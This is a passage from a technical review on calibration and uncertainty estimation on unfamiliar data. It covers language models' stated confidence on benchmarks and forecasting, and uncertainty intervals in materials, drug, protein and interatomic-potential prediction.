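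Most tests of these corrections, including those by Godau and colleagues and by Alexandari and colleagues, simulate the shift by resampling one dataset, so the appearance of each class can't change. Data from separate sources can violate the assumption in ways that resampling never does. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes a case in which the annotation standard for the new patients could not record one of the classes. Methods for estimating class frequencies and for detecting a mismatch did not reveal this, and the researchers concluded that the correction had to come from the patient group's documentation.

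## Language models' confidence on unfamiliar questions

A language model that answers questions in its own words has no fixed list of classes, as a classifier does, so researchers first have to decide what counts as its confidence. By most measures, language models are overconfident on hard questions. Training that rewards accurate confidence corrects much of this overconfidence on the subject used for training and some of it on other subjects. In forecasting contests, where nobody knows the answers yet, the best AI systems now score about as well as professionals.

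### How to get a confidence from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a softmax probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, one can compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, treating the model as a four-class classifier. This works less well on open questions, because one answer can take many forms. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 50% and "It's Paris" 40%, no single reply has more than 50%, although the model is at least 90% confident that the answer is Paris. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, add that the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can sum the probabilities of all the correct ones.

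One way to measure a language model's confidence is to show it a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read off the probability of the token "true". This method, called P(True), comes from a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues. A simpler way is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Most tests of commercial models use this method because it works even when a company doesn't reveal its model's token probabilities.

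One can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten replies give the same answer, the confidence is 70%. Ten replies take ten times as much computation as one, and like an ensemble, this method can't detect a mistake that all the replies share. One can also train a probe, a small linear model that uses the network's internal activations to predict whether the network will answer correctly. Running a probe takes almost no extra computation, but training it requires questions with known answers.

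*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things these methods can estimate: the probability that a particular reply is right, and the probability that the model will solve the question if asked again. If a model solves a question in 70% of its attempts, a confidence of 70% has a squared error of zero as an estimate of its ability to solve the question, but an average squared error of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$ as a forecast for individual replies. The difference between the two errors is always the variance of correctness between attempts, which is $\mu(1-\mu)$ for a model that solves the question with probability $\mu$.

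Yang and colleagues compared methods of estimating this ability before the model answers. They had each model answer every question 100 times and measured the squared gap between its confidence and its share of right answers. The table shows results for two models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and SimpleQA, a set of short but hard factual questions. The last column gives the score for confidence drawn at random between 0 and 100%.

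| | Stated percentage | Probability of "yes, I can answer" | Probe | Random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.047 | 0.278 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 0.467 | 0.601 | 0.031 | 0.311 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.306 |
| gpt-oss-20b, SimpleQA | 0.189 | 0.600 | 0.026 | 0.301 |

On SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B's stated percentages were worse than random numbers. The probe did far better, but it had been trained on labelled questions. When Yang and colleagues also used training questions to recalibrate the stated percentages, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.467 to 0.027 (lower is better), slightly better than the probe's. Much of the probe's advantage on SimpleQA therefore came from the labelled examples. As with temperature scaling, such examples aren't available for a new kind of question.

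### What "out-of-distribution" means for a language model

In the image experiments, researchers knew the training set and could choose test images unlike it. The companies behind the leading language models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether it included a particular question or one much like it. The data also cover so many subjects that an obscure question is usually rare in the training distribution rather than outside it.

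Testers have imperfect ways to test a language model on unfamiliar questions. They can write new questions and keep them private, or ask about events that happened after the model's training ended. They can also train a model further on one known subject and test it on another. That test is "out-of-distribution" only relative to the last stage of training, because the model may have seen the test subject, or even the test questions, during pretraining.

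A new question can still be familiar to a language model. For example, a newly written algebra problem can closely resemble thousands of old ones. The tests of time-series forecasting models likewise showed that new data can be familiar.

### Post-training and a model's own answers

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which is a proper scoring rule. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Neither of these post-training goals requires the model's probabilities to match frequencies.

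Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models could judge fairly well whether their own answers were right. They also trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they knew the answer, but these estimates transferred only partly to new kinds of task. OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had made GPT-4's calibration worse.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured this effect on six models with public weights from both before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. It used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and compared the probabilities the models gave to all four options with how often each option was right. The table shows the ECE of the larger model from each of the three families.

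| | Pretrained only | After instruction tuning | After tuning, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Across all six models, instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by an average of 0.131. Presenting the question as a chat, as most users do, raised ECE by another 0.027. Earlier work offers two explanations for why post-training harms calibration. The reward models that grade answers during training tend to score confident answers higher, whether they are right or wrong. Optimising for the preferred answer also concentrates probability on it at the expense of alternatives that may be correct.

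Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that the chat format matters because it marks an answer as the model's own. To test this, they asked the model how likely each of the four options for each question was to be right. They presented each option in identical wording, once as the model's earlier reply and once as a suggestion from the user.

The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 when the models chose from phrases such as "low" and "very high". The difference varied a lot between models. With stated percentages, it was 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model and 1.5 points for the larger Llama model.

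This suggests an easy remedy, which is to present the model's answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence. When models stated confidence as a percentage, this lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.179 on average. But three of the four options in every question are wrong, so anything that lowers confidence on all questions will improve calibration in this test. The remedy might worsen calibration on easy questions, where models can be underconfident.

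### Calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration figures for hard questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Each model gives an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100% (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The published calibration error is a squared variant of ECE, like the one in the AugMix tests, in percentage points.

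When *Humanity's Last Exam* first appeared, models typically got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80. Both figures have since improved a great deal. The table gives selected results from Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam. The last column shows roughly what the calibration error would be if a model with the same accuracy were 100% confident in every answer.

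| Accuracy | Calibration error | Error with 100% confidence throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 54.8% (the highest) | 39 | 45 |
| 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| 2.7% (the lowest) | 89 | 97 |

Some of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, which leaves less room for overconfidence. The most accurate model's calibration error of 39 is not far below the 45 it would get by claiming certainty every time. But accuracy doesn't determine calibration. Two models that are about 46% accurate have errors of 20 and 51, and two that are about 21% accurate have errors of 34 and 72.

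The way the organisers chose the questions exaggerates overconfidence. They considered an open-ended question only if several leading models had failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 candidate questions with 70% confidence and gets 300 wrong. If the exam keeps only those 300, the model's accuracy on it is zero and its calibration error is 70 percentage points. The selection affects newer models less because they were not used in it, but it may still affect them somewhat because models often make the same mistakes.

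Errors in the exam also inflate the figures. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had specialists check every question and its official answer. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The corrections improved calibration, as expected, because a model that confidently gives the right answer appears overconfident when the official answer is wrong.

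| | Accuracy before and after correction | Calibration error before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, all questions | 33.4% to 43.3% | 45 to 36 |
| GPT-5.2, questions with a corrected problem or answer | 14.4% to 52.5% | 63 to 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, all questions | 39.0% to 46.8% | 40 to 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, questions with a corrected problem or answer | 20.0% to 50.2% | 59 to 27 |

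These results may make the models look slightly better than they are, because the checkers used answers from leading models as supporting evidence. Even so, most of the overall calibration error remained. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which created the exam with Scale, released a new version of its own continually corrected edition.

The exam's creators described high calibration errors as a sign of hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that either can occur without the other. A model that invents every answer but states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero, while a model that never hallucinates has the highest possible calibration error if it is always right but always states 0% confidence.

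### Difficulty and unfamiliarity

The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are both hard and rare, so the exam can't show whether difficulty or rarity causes models' overconfidence. Separating the two requires varying one while holding the other fixed.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) used a test called LifeEval to vary a question's difficulty while keeping its subject and wording the same. They gave 11 models, released in 2024 and 2025, a person's sex and current age. Each model guessed the person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A narrower range makes the question harder. US government life tables give the actual probability. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance.

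For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. On the easiest questions, they tended to be underconfident. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder or easier.

The models' guesses were nearly as good as possible. On average, guesses from the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a 54.2% chance of being within the range, compared with 52.8% for the six ordinary chat models and 56.8% for the best possible guesses. Most of the miscalibration therefore came from the stated probabilities rather than from a lack of knowledge about lifespans.

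Michael and colleagues also measured the slope of overconfidence against question difficulty. The slope would be 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for a model that is equally confident in its best guess however hard the question is.

| | Average confidence | Average success | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.73 |
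| Claude Haiku 3 (the steepest slope) | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

Claude Haiku 3, like the network that stays at 90%, barely adjusted its confidence to the range. The reasoning models adjusted theirs much better. But the width of the range is visible in the question, while the difficulty of a physics problem often isn't. Models were again overconfident on logic puzzles from law-school admission tests, the hardest of the study's ordinary question sets.

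LifeEval shows that difficulty alone can cause overconfidence. Isolating the effect of unfamiliarity would require common and rare questions that a model answers equally well. If the model were right on 60% of both sets, but its average confidence were 65% on the common questions and 80% on the rare ones, difficulty couldn't explain the extra 15 points. Abe and colleagues made this kind of matched comparison for image ensembles, but none of these language-model tests was designed to do so. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that models make up more about rare medical conditions, which training data cover thinly, but that evidence concerns accuracy and doesn't show whether confidence falls by a similar amount.

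*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing unfamiliarity because it includes questions whose answers a model can't have learned. A quarter of its 200 private multiple-choice questions are "unknowable", such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day in 2026. The others test spatial reasoning, exact calculation and the recall of single words from well-known books. Each question has four options, so a random guess with 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875 when the score counts only the confidence in the chosen answer.

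Of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models scored worse than they would have by guessing randomly and reporting 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367, mainly because it was severely overconfident on spatial and word-recall questions.

On the unknowable questions, most models stated about 25% confidence, which is consistent with guessing. They were right much more often than that, so they were underconfident. This is presumably because some of the wrong options were less plausible than the right one, though the single human tester got only 28% of these questions right. The low confidence is encouraging, but the wording of these questions makes it fairly obvious that the answer can't be known. Word recall is a more demanding test because the wording gives no such indication. A model may answer other questions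 about a novel well but be unable to recall the fifth word of its seventh chapter.

The human tester, who had one minute per question and access to the internet, had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions while the tester was right on 70.5%. Giving every answer a confidence equal to overall accuracy would score 0.143 at Gemini's accuracy and 0.208 at the tester's. Gemini beat this baseline by 0.040 and the tester beat it by 0.103. The tester was therefore considerably better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although one person is too few to represent people in general.

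### Rewarding accurate confidence

Companies train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model tries each problem several times and gets a reward for every right answer. A wrong answer gets no reward however confident the model was, so this reward doesn't encourage the model to state its confidence accurately.

A natural remedy is to add a proper scoring rule to the reward. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the stated confidence, the total reward is

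$$R = c + 1 - (p - c)^2$$

If an answer has a probability $a$ of being right, the expected penalty for stating confidence $p$ is $a(1-p)^2 + (1-a)p^2$, which is smallest when $p = a$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 at a stated confidence of 60% and 0.40 at 100%. The first term, $c$, is still necessary because without it, a model could earn the full reward by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence.

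Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, extended this idea by asking the model for its confidence twice. Before thinking, the model can judge only the question, so they compared its first confidence with the share of its attempts at that question that were correct. After answering, it can also judge its own solution, so they compared its second confidence with whether that answer was right. They trained two models on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested them on 1,000 similar problems and on three other sets: GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA (general trivia) and SimpleQA (the hard factual questions described earlier).

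The table shows the ECE of the larger model (30 billion weights) under several training schemes. For schemes that produce two confidences, it gives the ECE of the second.

| | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.137 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| Accuracy reward and confidence before thinking | 0.023 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |
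| Accuracy reward and confidence after answering | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| CALIBER (both confidences) | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |
| Accuracy with CALIBER | 81.7% | 58.0% | 57.0% | 4.9% |

Rewarding only right answers made calibration worse on all four sets. The scores in that row match those of a model that states about 99% confidence every time.

The third row shows that good calibration on familiar questions can be misleading. The model's ECE on mathematics is almost as low as CALIBER's, but the figures in the row are consistent with a model that states about 80% confidence on every question in all four sets. It learned that figure on mathematics, where 80% was nearly correct because it solved 83% of the problems. On SimpleQA it was still about 80% confident but answered only 5% of the questions correctly.

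CALIBER's gain carried over to other subjects. In the smaller model, which has seven billion weights, ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.028 on mathematics, from 0.419 to 0.093 on GPQA, from 0.276 to 0.082 on TriviaQA and from 0.720 to 0.296 on SimpleQA. The training removed 87% of the error on mathematics, the subject it used, and between 59% and 78% on the others. The smaller model's remaining error on those subjects was still about 3 to 11 times its error on mathematics. The larger model's remaining error on SimpleQA was about 18 times its error on mathematics.

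Another way to judge the transfer is to compare the Brier score with that of a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy on each set. On TriviaQA, the smaller model scored 0.173, well below the constant forecast's 0.233. On GPQA it scored 0.246, slightly worse than the constant's 0.236, so its confidence contained almost no useful information about individual science questions. On SimpleQA it scored 0.163, while a constant forecast of 5% would have scored 0.048. Choosing these constants requires knowing the accuracy in advance, but the comparison shows how much room for improvement is left.

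The larger model's results also offer a rough way to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. With CALIBER, it answered 58% of GPQA and 57% of TriviaQA correctly, but its ECE was 0.025 on GPQA and 0.111 on TriviaQA. Difficulty can't explain that gap, but unfamiliarity might, because science questions that require reasoning are arguably closer than trivia to the mathematics the model trained on. However, GPQA is multiple choice, which could make confidence easier to judge, and the model may have learned much of the trivia in pretraining.

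Finlay and colleagues tested whether it matters which target goes with which confidence by swapping the two. In the smaller model, the swapped version had a slightly lower ECE than CALIBER on mathematics (0.028 for CALIBER, 0.024 swapped), but a higher ECE on the other subjects (0.082 and 0.128 on TriviaQA, 0.296 and 0.529 on SimpleQA). As in the 2019 benchmark, choosing by results on the familiar data, here mathematics, would have favored the version that did worse on unfamiliar questions.

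The researchers picked the best version of each model using the same mathematics problems on which they report results, so the mathematics figures are probably a little too good. The other three sets don't have this problem. CALIBER wasn't always the best method. On SimpleQA, a rival that rewards a mixture of the two targets gave the larger model an ECE of 0.374, compared with CALIBER's 0.399, although the rival's confidence scores were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On the three unfamiliar sets, reading its own solution raised the smaller model's confidence by an average of only 5.0 points for right answers and lowered it by only 3.6 for wrong ones.

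Bayesian fine-tuning and ensembles of fine-tuned models can also make a language model's confidence more accurate, but they too only partly corrected it on subjects far from the training data.

### Forecasts of events after training

The strongest evidence that language models are not generally overconfident comes from forecasting. The answer to a question about next month can't be in the training data. Forecasting contests grade the probabilities, so a forecaster who is often confidently wrong scores poorly.

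The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares AI systems (bots) with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The table shows how the gap has changed. Negative scores mean the professionals were ahead.

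| Period | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a paper by the benchmark's organisers, reports a similar result. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record.

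The two sides could still differ moderately despite the statistical tie, because results vary so much between questions that the comparison could miss such a difference. Individually, four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The tie also depends on choosing good bots. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, so combining forecasts didn't make up for the weaker ones.

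These results are compatible with severe overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam because the tasks differ in more than novelty. A question about the future is clearly uncertain, like LifeEval's questions about lifespans, and past events often provide a base rate. Forecasting bots also usually search for recent news before they answer. An exam question has a definite answer, and a model can reach a wrong one through reasoning that looks sound at every step. The exam's questions, unlike forecasting questions, were also selected because leading models had already got them wrong.

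Wilson's figures are overall scores, which combine calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Two teams with the same score can differ in both, so the tie doesn't show that the bots' probabilities are as well calibrated as the professionals'.

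## Predicting new molecules, proteins and experimental results

In chemistry, biology and materials science, the most useful predictions are often about things unlike anything measured so far, such as a molecule with a new chemical core or a protein with more mutations than any in the laboratory's records. Models usually make larger errors on such cases, and their uncertainty estimates often don't increase enough to reflect this. Some methods still correctly identify the worst predictions but badly underestimate their errors.

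### How researchers simulate novelty

Researchers can test a model on new cases without waiting for new measurements by hiding part of the existing data. A random split makes the test too easy because scientific records often come in groups of near-duplicates. Suppose a dataset has ten records for each grade of steel, and a random fifth of all records forms the test set. The chance that a test record has no other record of its grade in the training data is $0.2^9$, about one in two million. The score therefore measures how well the model interpolates between nearly identical steels rather than how well it predicts new ones.

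A stricter test withholds whole groups, such as all molecules with the same core (the scaffold), a family of alloys, or all proteins with more than a given number of mutations. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,375 such tests built from six materials datasets. Some withhold a cluster of similar crystals, and others withhold isolated materials or rare values of the property. Their new method for splitting the data compares atoms' local surroundings, because crystals that look different overall can contain the same local arrangements. For five of the datasets, they chose the number of clusters that made the models' errors largest, so these tests may be harder than making predictions for a typical new material.

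Companies can also split their data by date. Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, argue that this is the most realistic test for drug discovery. Random splits and splits by chemical structure are usually too optimistic or too pessimistic, because neither follows how a project moves from one group of molecules to the next.

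### Intervals that miss the new cases

Many scientific models predict a number and give an interval around it. Coverage is the share of true values $y_i$ that fall inside their intervals, from $l_i$ to $u_i$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,l_i \le y_i \le u_i\,]$$

Calibrated 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Width matters too, because intervals wide enough to include every possible value will always contain the true one.

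*SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of lost coverage in predicting the tensile strength of steel, in megapascals (MPa), from its composition and heat treatment. The model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, rather than a neural network. The interval method estimates a low and a high percentile for each steel, then moves both limits by a fixed amount so that about 90% of held-out examples fall within their intervals. This is a form of conformal prediction, and like temperature scaling it relies on the held-out examples resembling the new ones.

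| Withheld from training | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width (MPa) | Width needed for 90% (MPa, rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 | 375 |
| Whole grades | 83.1% | 357 | 576 |
| Whole families | 76.1% | 385 | 718 |
| Whole data sources | 37.6% | 412 | 911 |

The last column gives the width that would cover 90% of normally distributed errors, which is 3.29 times the typical error of a similar model. On new sources the typical error was 2.4 times as large as on random records, but the intervals were only 9% wider, so an engineer who saw only the intervals would have had almost no warning of the larger errors.

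The same problem affects probabilities calculated from the intervals. For one common steel, the system predicted 1,746 MPa, with an interval from 1,546 to 1,945. It can convert such an interval into the probability that the steel meets a required minimum. The calculation assumes normally distributed errors, here with a standard deviation of about 121 MPa, which gives an 89% probability of meeting a minimum of 1,600 MPa. If the steel came from a new source and the standard deviation were really 277 MPa, the probability would be 70%. Volkov and colleagues warn that these probabilities need checking against real pass-or-fail results before anyone relies on them.

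Fixed-width prediction intervals can keep their coverage on new data if the model's errors don't grow. In *Prediction of lattice thermal conductivity of half-Heusler compounds by machine learning* (2026), 90% intervals contained 36 of 39 measured values, even though each interval was based only on errors from other chemical clusters. The intervals were wide, spanning a factor of 2.85 either way, and the paper calls the test weak because all the errors came from the same 39 compounds.

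Intervals can also have good coverage when the predictions are useless. *SPARC* (2026) tested a model of catalyst activity on 56 records whose cobalt levels did not appear in its training data. The 90% intervals covered all 56, but $R^2$ was −7.7, meaning the squared errors were nearly nine times as large as those from always predicting the average of the new records.

### Small chemical datasets and drug candidates

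Laboratories often have only a few hundred measured molecules when they start looking for better ones. Tom, Hickman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration and generalizability of probabilistic models on low-data chemical datasets with Dionysus*, tested five types of model on six datasets of 150 to 1,870 molecules. For numerical predictions, they checked coverage at every level instead of only at 90%. If $C(q)$ is the share of true values inside the intervals meant to contain a share $q$, the miscalibration area is

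$$\int_0^1 \lvert C(q) - q\rvert\, dq$$

The area is zero for a calibrated model. It would be 0.25 if every interval contained only half as many true values as it should.

To simulate novelty, they grouped similar molecules into clusters, set aside a fifth of the data from across the clusters for testing, and trained on a growing number of clusters. With few training clusters, most test molecules were unfamiliar. As they added clusters, accuracy improved. Calibration also generally improved for boosted trees and a Bayesian network, but it got worse for the three models based on Gaussian processes, including SNGP, particularly on the smaller datasets. These three models became underconfident. The researchers suggest that distance awareness, which is meant to prevent overconfidence, made them too uncertain about molecules unlike those in the other clusters.

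They also used the models to choose which molecules to measure next, which is the main practical use of uncertainty in this field. Bayesian optimisation ranks candidates by predicted value plus a multiple of the estimated uncertainty, so that the search includes some unfamiliar molecules. They searched a dataset of 1,116 molecules for the 10% that were least soluble in water. With one standard set of chemical descriptors, boosted trees and an ordinary Gaussian process each found about 88 of these on average, compared with 38 for the Bayesian network, 31 for SNGP and 26 for random choice. Choosing molecules by uncertainty alone produced more accurate and better-calibrated models but slowed the search for the best molecules.

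Friesacher and colleagues had far more data, from 15 of a pharmaceutical company's own laboratory tests, each covering about 5,000 to 92,000 compounds. They divided each test's history into five periods. They trained networks on the first one, two or three periods, tuned and recalibrated them on the next, and then used them to make predictions for the period after that.

Seven of the tests measured whether molecules act on a particular protein, and the other eight measured general properties such as solubility and toxicity. The protein tests changed more over time, both in the kinds of molecules and in the share that were active. On the general tests, an ensemble of 25 networks was among the best-calibrated methods in 13 of 24 comparisons, while a plain network was in 5. On the protein tests, the ensemble's advantage nearly disappeared. It was among the best in 13 of 21 comparisons, and the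 plain network was in 11. The researchers suspect the cause is the changing share of active molecules, which averaging the networks' predictions does not correct.

Recalibrating the ensemble on the intermediate period helped on 8 of the 15 tests, and it tended to help less when that period differed more from the final one. Past results were also a poor guide to choosing a method, since only 4 of the 15 tests had a method that stayed among the best calibrated for all three training histories.

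### Proteins with more mutations

Protein engineers usually start with a few mutations and want predictions for proteins with many. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering* (Greenman, Amini and Yang, 2025) compared seven methods on eight tasks, including three random splits for reference. The data came from 8,733 variants of an antibody-binding protein, 284,009 variants of a virus's shell protein, and 27,951 measurements of how well proteins withstand heat. One of the hardest tasks was to learn from variants of the binding protein with a single mutation and make predictions for variants with more.

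Two of the methods were a Gaussian process and a linear Bayesian model. The other five were versions of a convolutional network: dropout, an ensemble of five, variational inference in the last layer, and two methods in which a single network predicts its own uncertainty. Mean-variance estimation trains the network to output a variance along with each prediction. Evidential regression trains it to output a distribution over possible means and variances.

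No method was best in every case. The ensemble was often among the most accurate networks but also among the worst calibrated. The Gaussian process and the linear model were often better calibrated than the networks. For the binding protein and the virus protein, the miscalibration area usually rose only slightly as the task got harder, although prediction errors grew much more.

On the hardest tasks, the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error was near zero for most methods. A model's uncertainty estimates can therefore be about right on average without showing which predictions are least reliable.

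When Greenman and colleagues simulated a search for the best proteins, taking uncertainty into account usually beat random choice but never beat picking the highest predictions. They ran these searches on the random splits, so the results don't show whether uncertainty would help more with unfamiliar proteins.

### Simulating atoms outside the training data

Chemists use neural networks to predict the forces between atoms, because calculating them directly with quantum mechanics is slow. A simulation then moves the atoms step by step according to the predicted forces. The atoms can reach arrangements unlike the training data, where one bad prediction may push them into an impossible position.

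In *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*, Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023) compared an ensemble with three methods that need only one network: mean-variance estimation, evidential regression and a Gaussian mixture, which measures how unusual the network's internal representation of an arrangement of atoms is. For ammonia, they trained on 78 arrangements with energies up to 5 kilocalories per mole and tested on 200 with energies up to 100. The ensemble and the Gaussian mixture ranked the errors best. The Gaussian mixture had scored worst on another dataset, where the test molecules resembled the training data, so comparing the methods only on familiar data would have been misleading.

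Half of the ammonia simulations stayed physically possible with the ensemble, compared with 42% for evidential regression, 33% for the Gaussian mixture and 25% for mean-variance estimation. The researchers then used each method to search for arrangements of atoms where its uncertainty was highest, and added 40 of these to its training data over two rounds. The share of simulations that stayed physically possible rose by 52 percentage points for the Gaussian mixture and by roughly 30 to 40 for the others. After this, only the ensemble accurately predicted the energy that ammonia needs to turn inside out, but it took about five times as much computation to train.

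Like a classifier's confidence, the uncertainty a model gives for a numerical prediction can rank errors well and still be far too low, as Tan and colleagues note. Suppose three predictions have standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3, and their errors are 5, 10 and 15. The standard deviations rank the errors perfectly, but intervals of two standard deviations on either side of the predictions miss all three true values.

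*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 members, for predicting the energies and forces of carbon atoms. On familiar data, the ensemble whose members trained on random resamples of the data had the strongest correlation between uncertainty and error, but it was often overconfident. A dropout ensemble had a weaker correlation, but its average uncertainty was at least as large as its average error.

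They then stretched and compressed three forms of carbon by up to 10% and predicted the energy. For graphene and graphite, the predictions were good near the normal spacing of the atoms, but under strong compression or stretching the error often grew faster than the uncertainty. The predictions for diamond were worse. Its energy should rise as the crystal stretches, but the predicted energy levelled off while the stated uncertainty stayed low. Most of the correct values fell more than one standard deviation from the prediction, whereas only about a third should.

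The training data contained hundreds of diamond structures, but their arrangements of neighbouring atoms barely overlapped with those in the test. Training on the same material was therefore not enough to prevent the error. All four kinds of ensemble made it, so agreement among their members was no evidence that they were right.

### Confidence of structure predictors on novel targets

AlphaFold and similar systems predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. They also give a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, that estimates the structure's local accuracy. The score is not the probability that the whole structure is right.

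In *Assessing Structural Classification Using AlphaFold2 Models Through ECOD‐Based Comparative Analysis*, AlphaFold2's confidence score, pLDDT, tracked the actual error closely. Its most common values were slightly lower for proteins outside the training set than for those in it, as they should be. But pLDDT can still be high for sequences that don't correspond to real proteins. *Folding the unfoldable 2* tested structure prediction systems on such spurious sequences, which had entered databases by mistake. AlphaFold 3 gave those of up to 50 amino acids an average pLDDT of 81, which the study counts as medium confidence. The older AlphaFold 2 gave them 71, and ESMFold gave them 56.

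Drug designers need to know how a small molecule, or ligand, sits in a protein, and co-folding models predict the structure of the two together. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* tested four of these models on Runs N' Poses, a set of 2,600 protein–ligand systems, and found that accuracy fell clearly as the systems became less like the training data. According to IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models*, the success rate dropped to about 20% for the most novel ligand positions.

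In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) examined whether the models' confidence indicates which predictions are right. They used predictions from seven co-folding models on the same benchmark, with 25 predicted positions for each ligand. They counted a position as correct if it was within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of the measured position and reproduced most of the contacts with the protein.

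Choosing the position with the highest confidence gave a correct answer 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for choosing at random. In about three quarters of cases the choice couldn't matter, because all 25 positions were right or all were wrong. In the remaining cases, choosing by confidence raised the success rate from 54.3% to 61.4%.

Agreement among the 25 positions was more informative. The researchers measured how far each position lies from its three nearest neighbours and counted any distance above 2 ångströms as no agreement. The table compares this score with the models' own confidence in the contact between ligand and protein. Guessing would score 50% in the first row.

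| Average over seven models | Model's confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of scoring a correct prediction above an incorrect one | 75.7% | 86.6% |
| Correct among the highest-scoring tenth | 92.1% | 96.1% |
| Correct among the lowest-scoring tenth | 27.3% | 5.8% |

Agreement between positions remained useful on unfamiliar systems. The top prediction was correct in 82% of cases where the positions agreed closely but the system was unlike the training data, compared with 31% where the positions disagreed but the system was similar to the training data. Broster and colleagues designed their score after studying the same benchmark, which may have slightly improved its results, but the distance between the two closest positions alone did almost as well.

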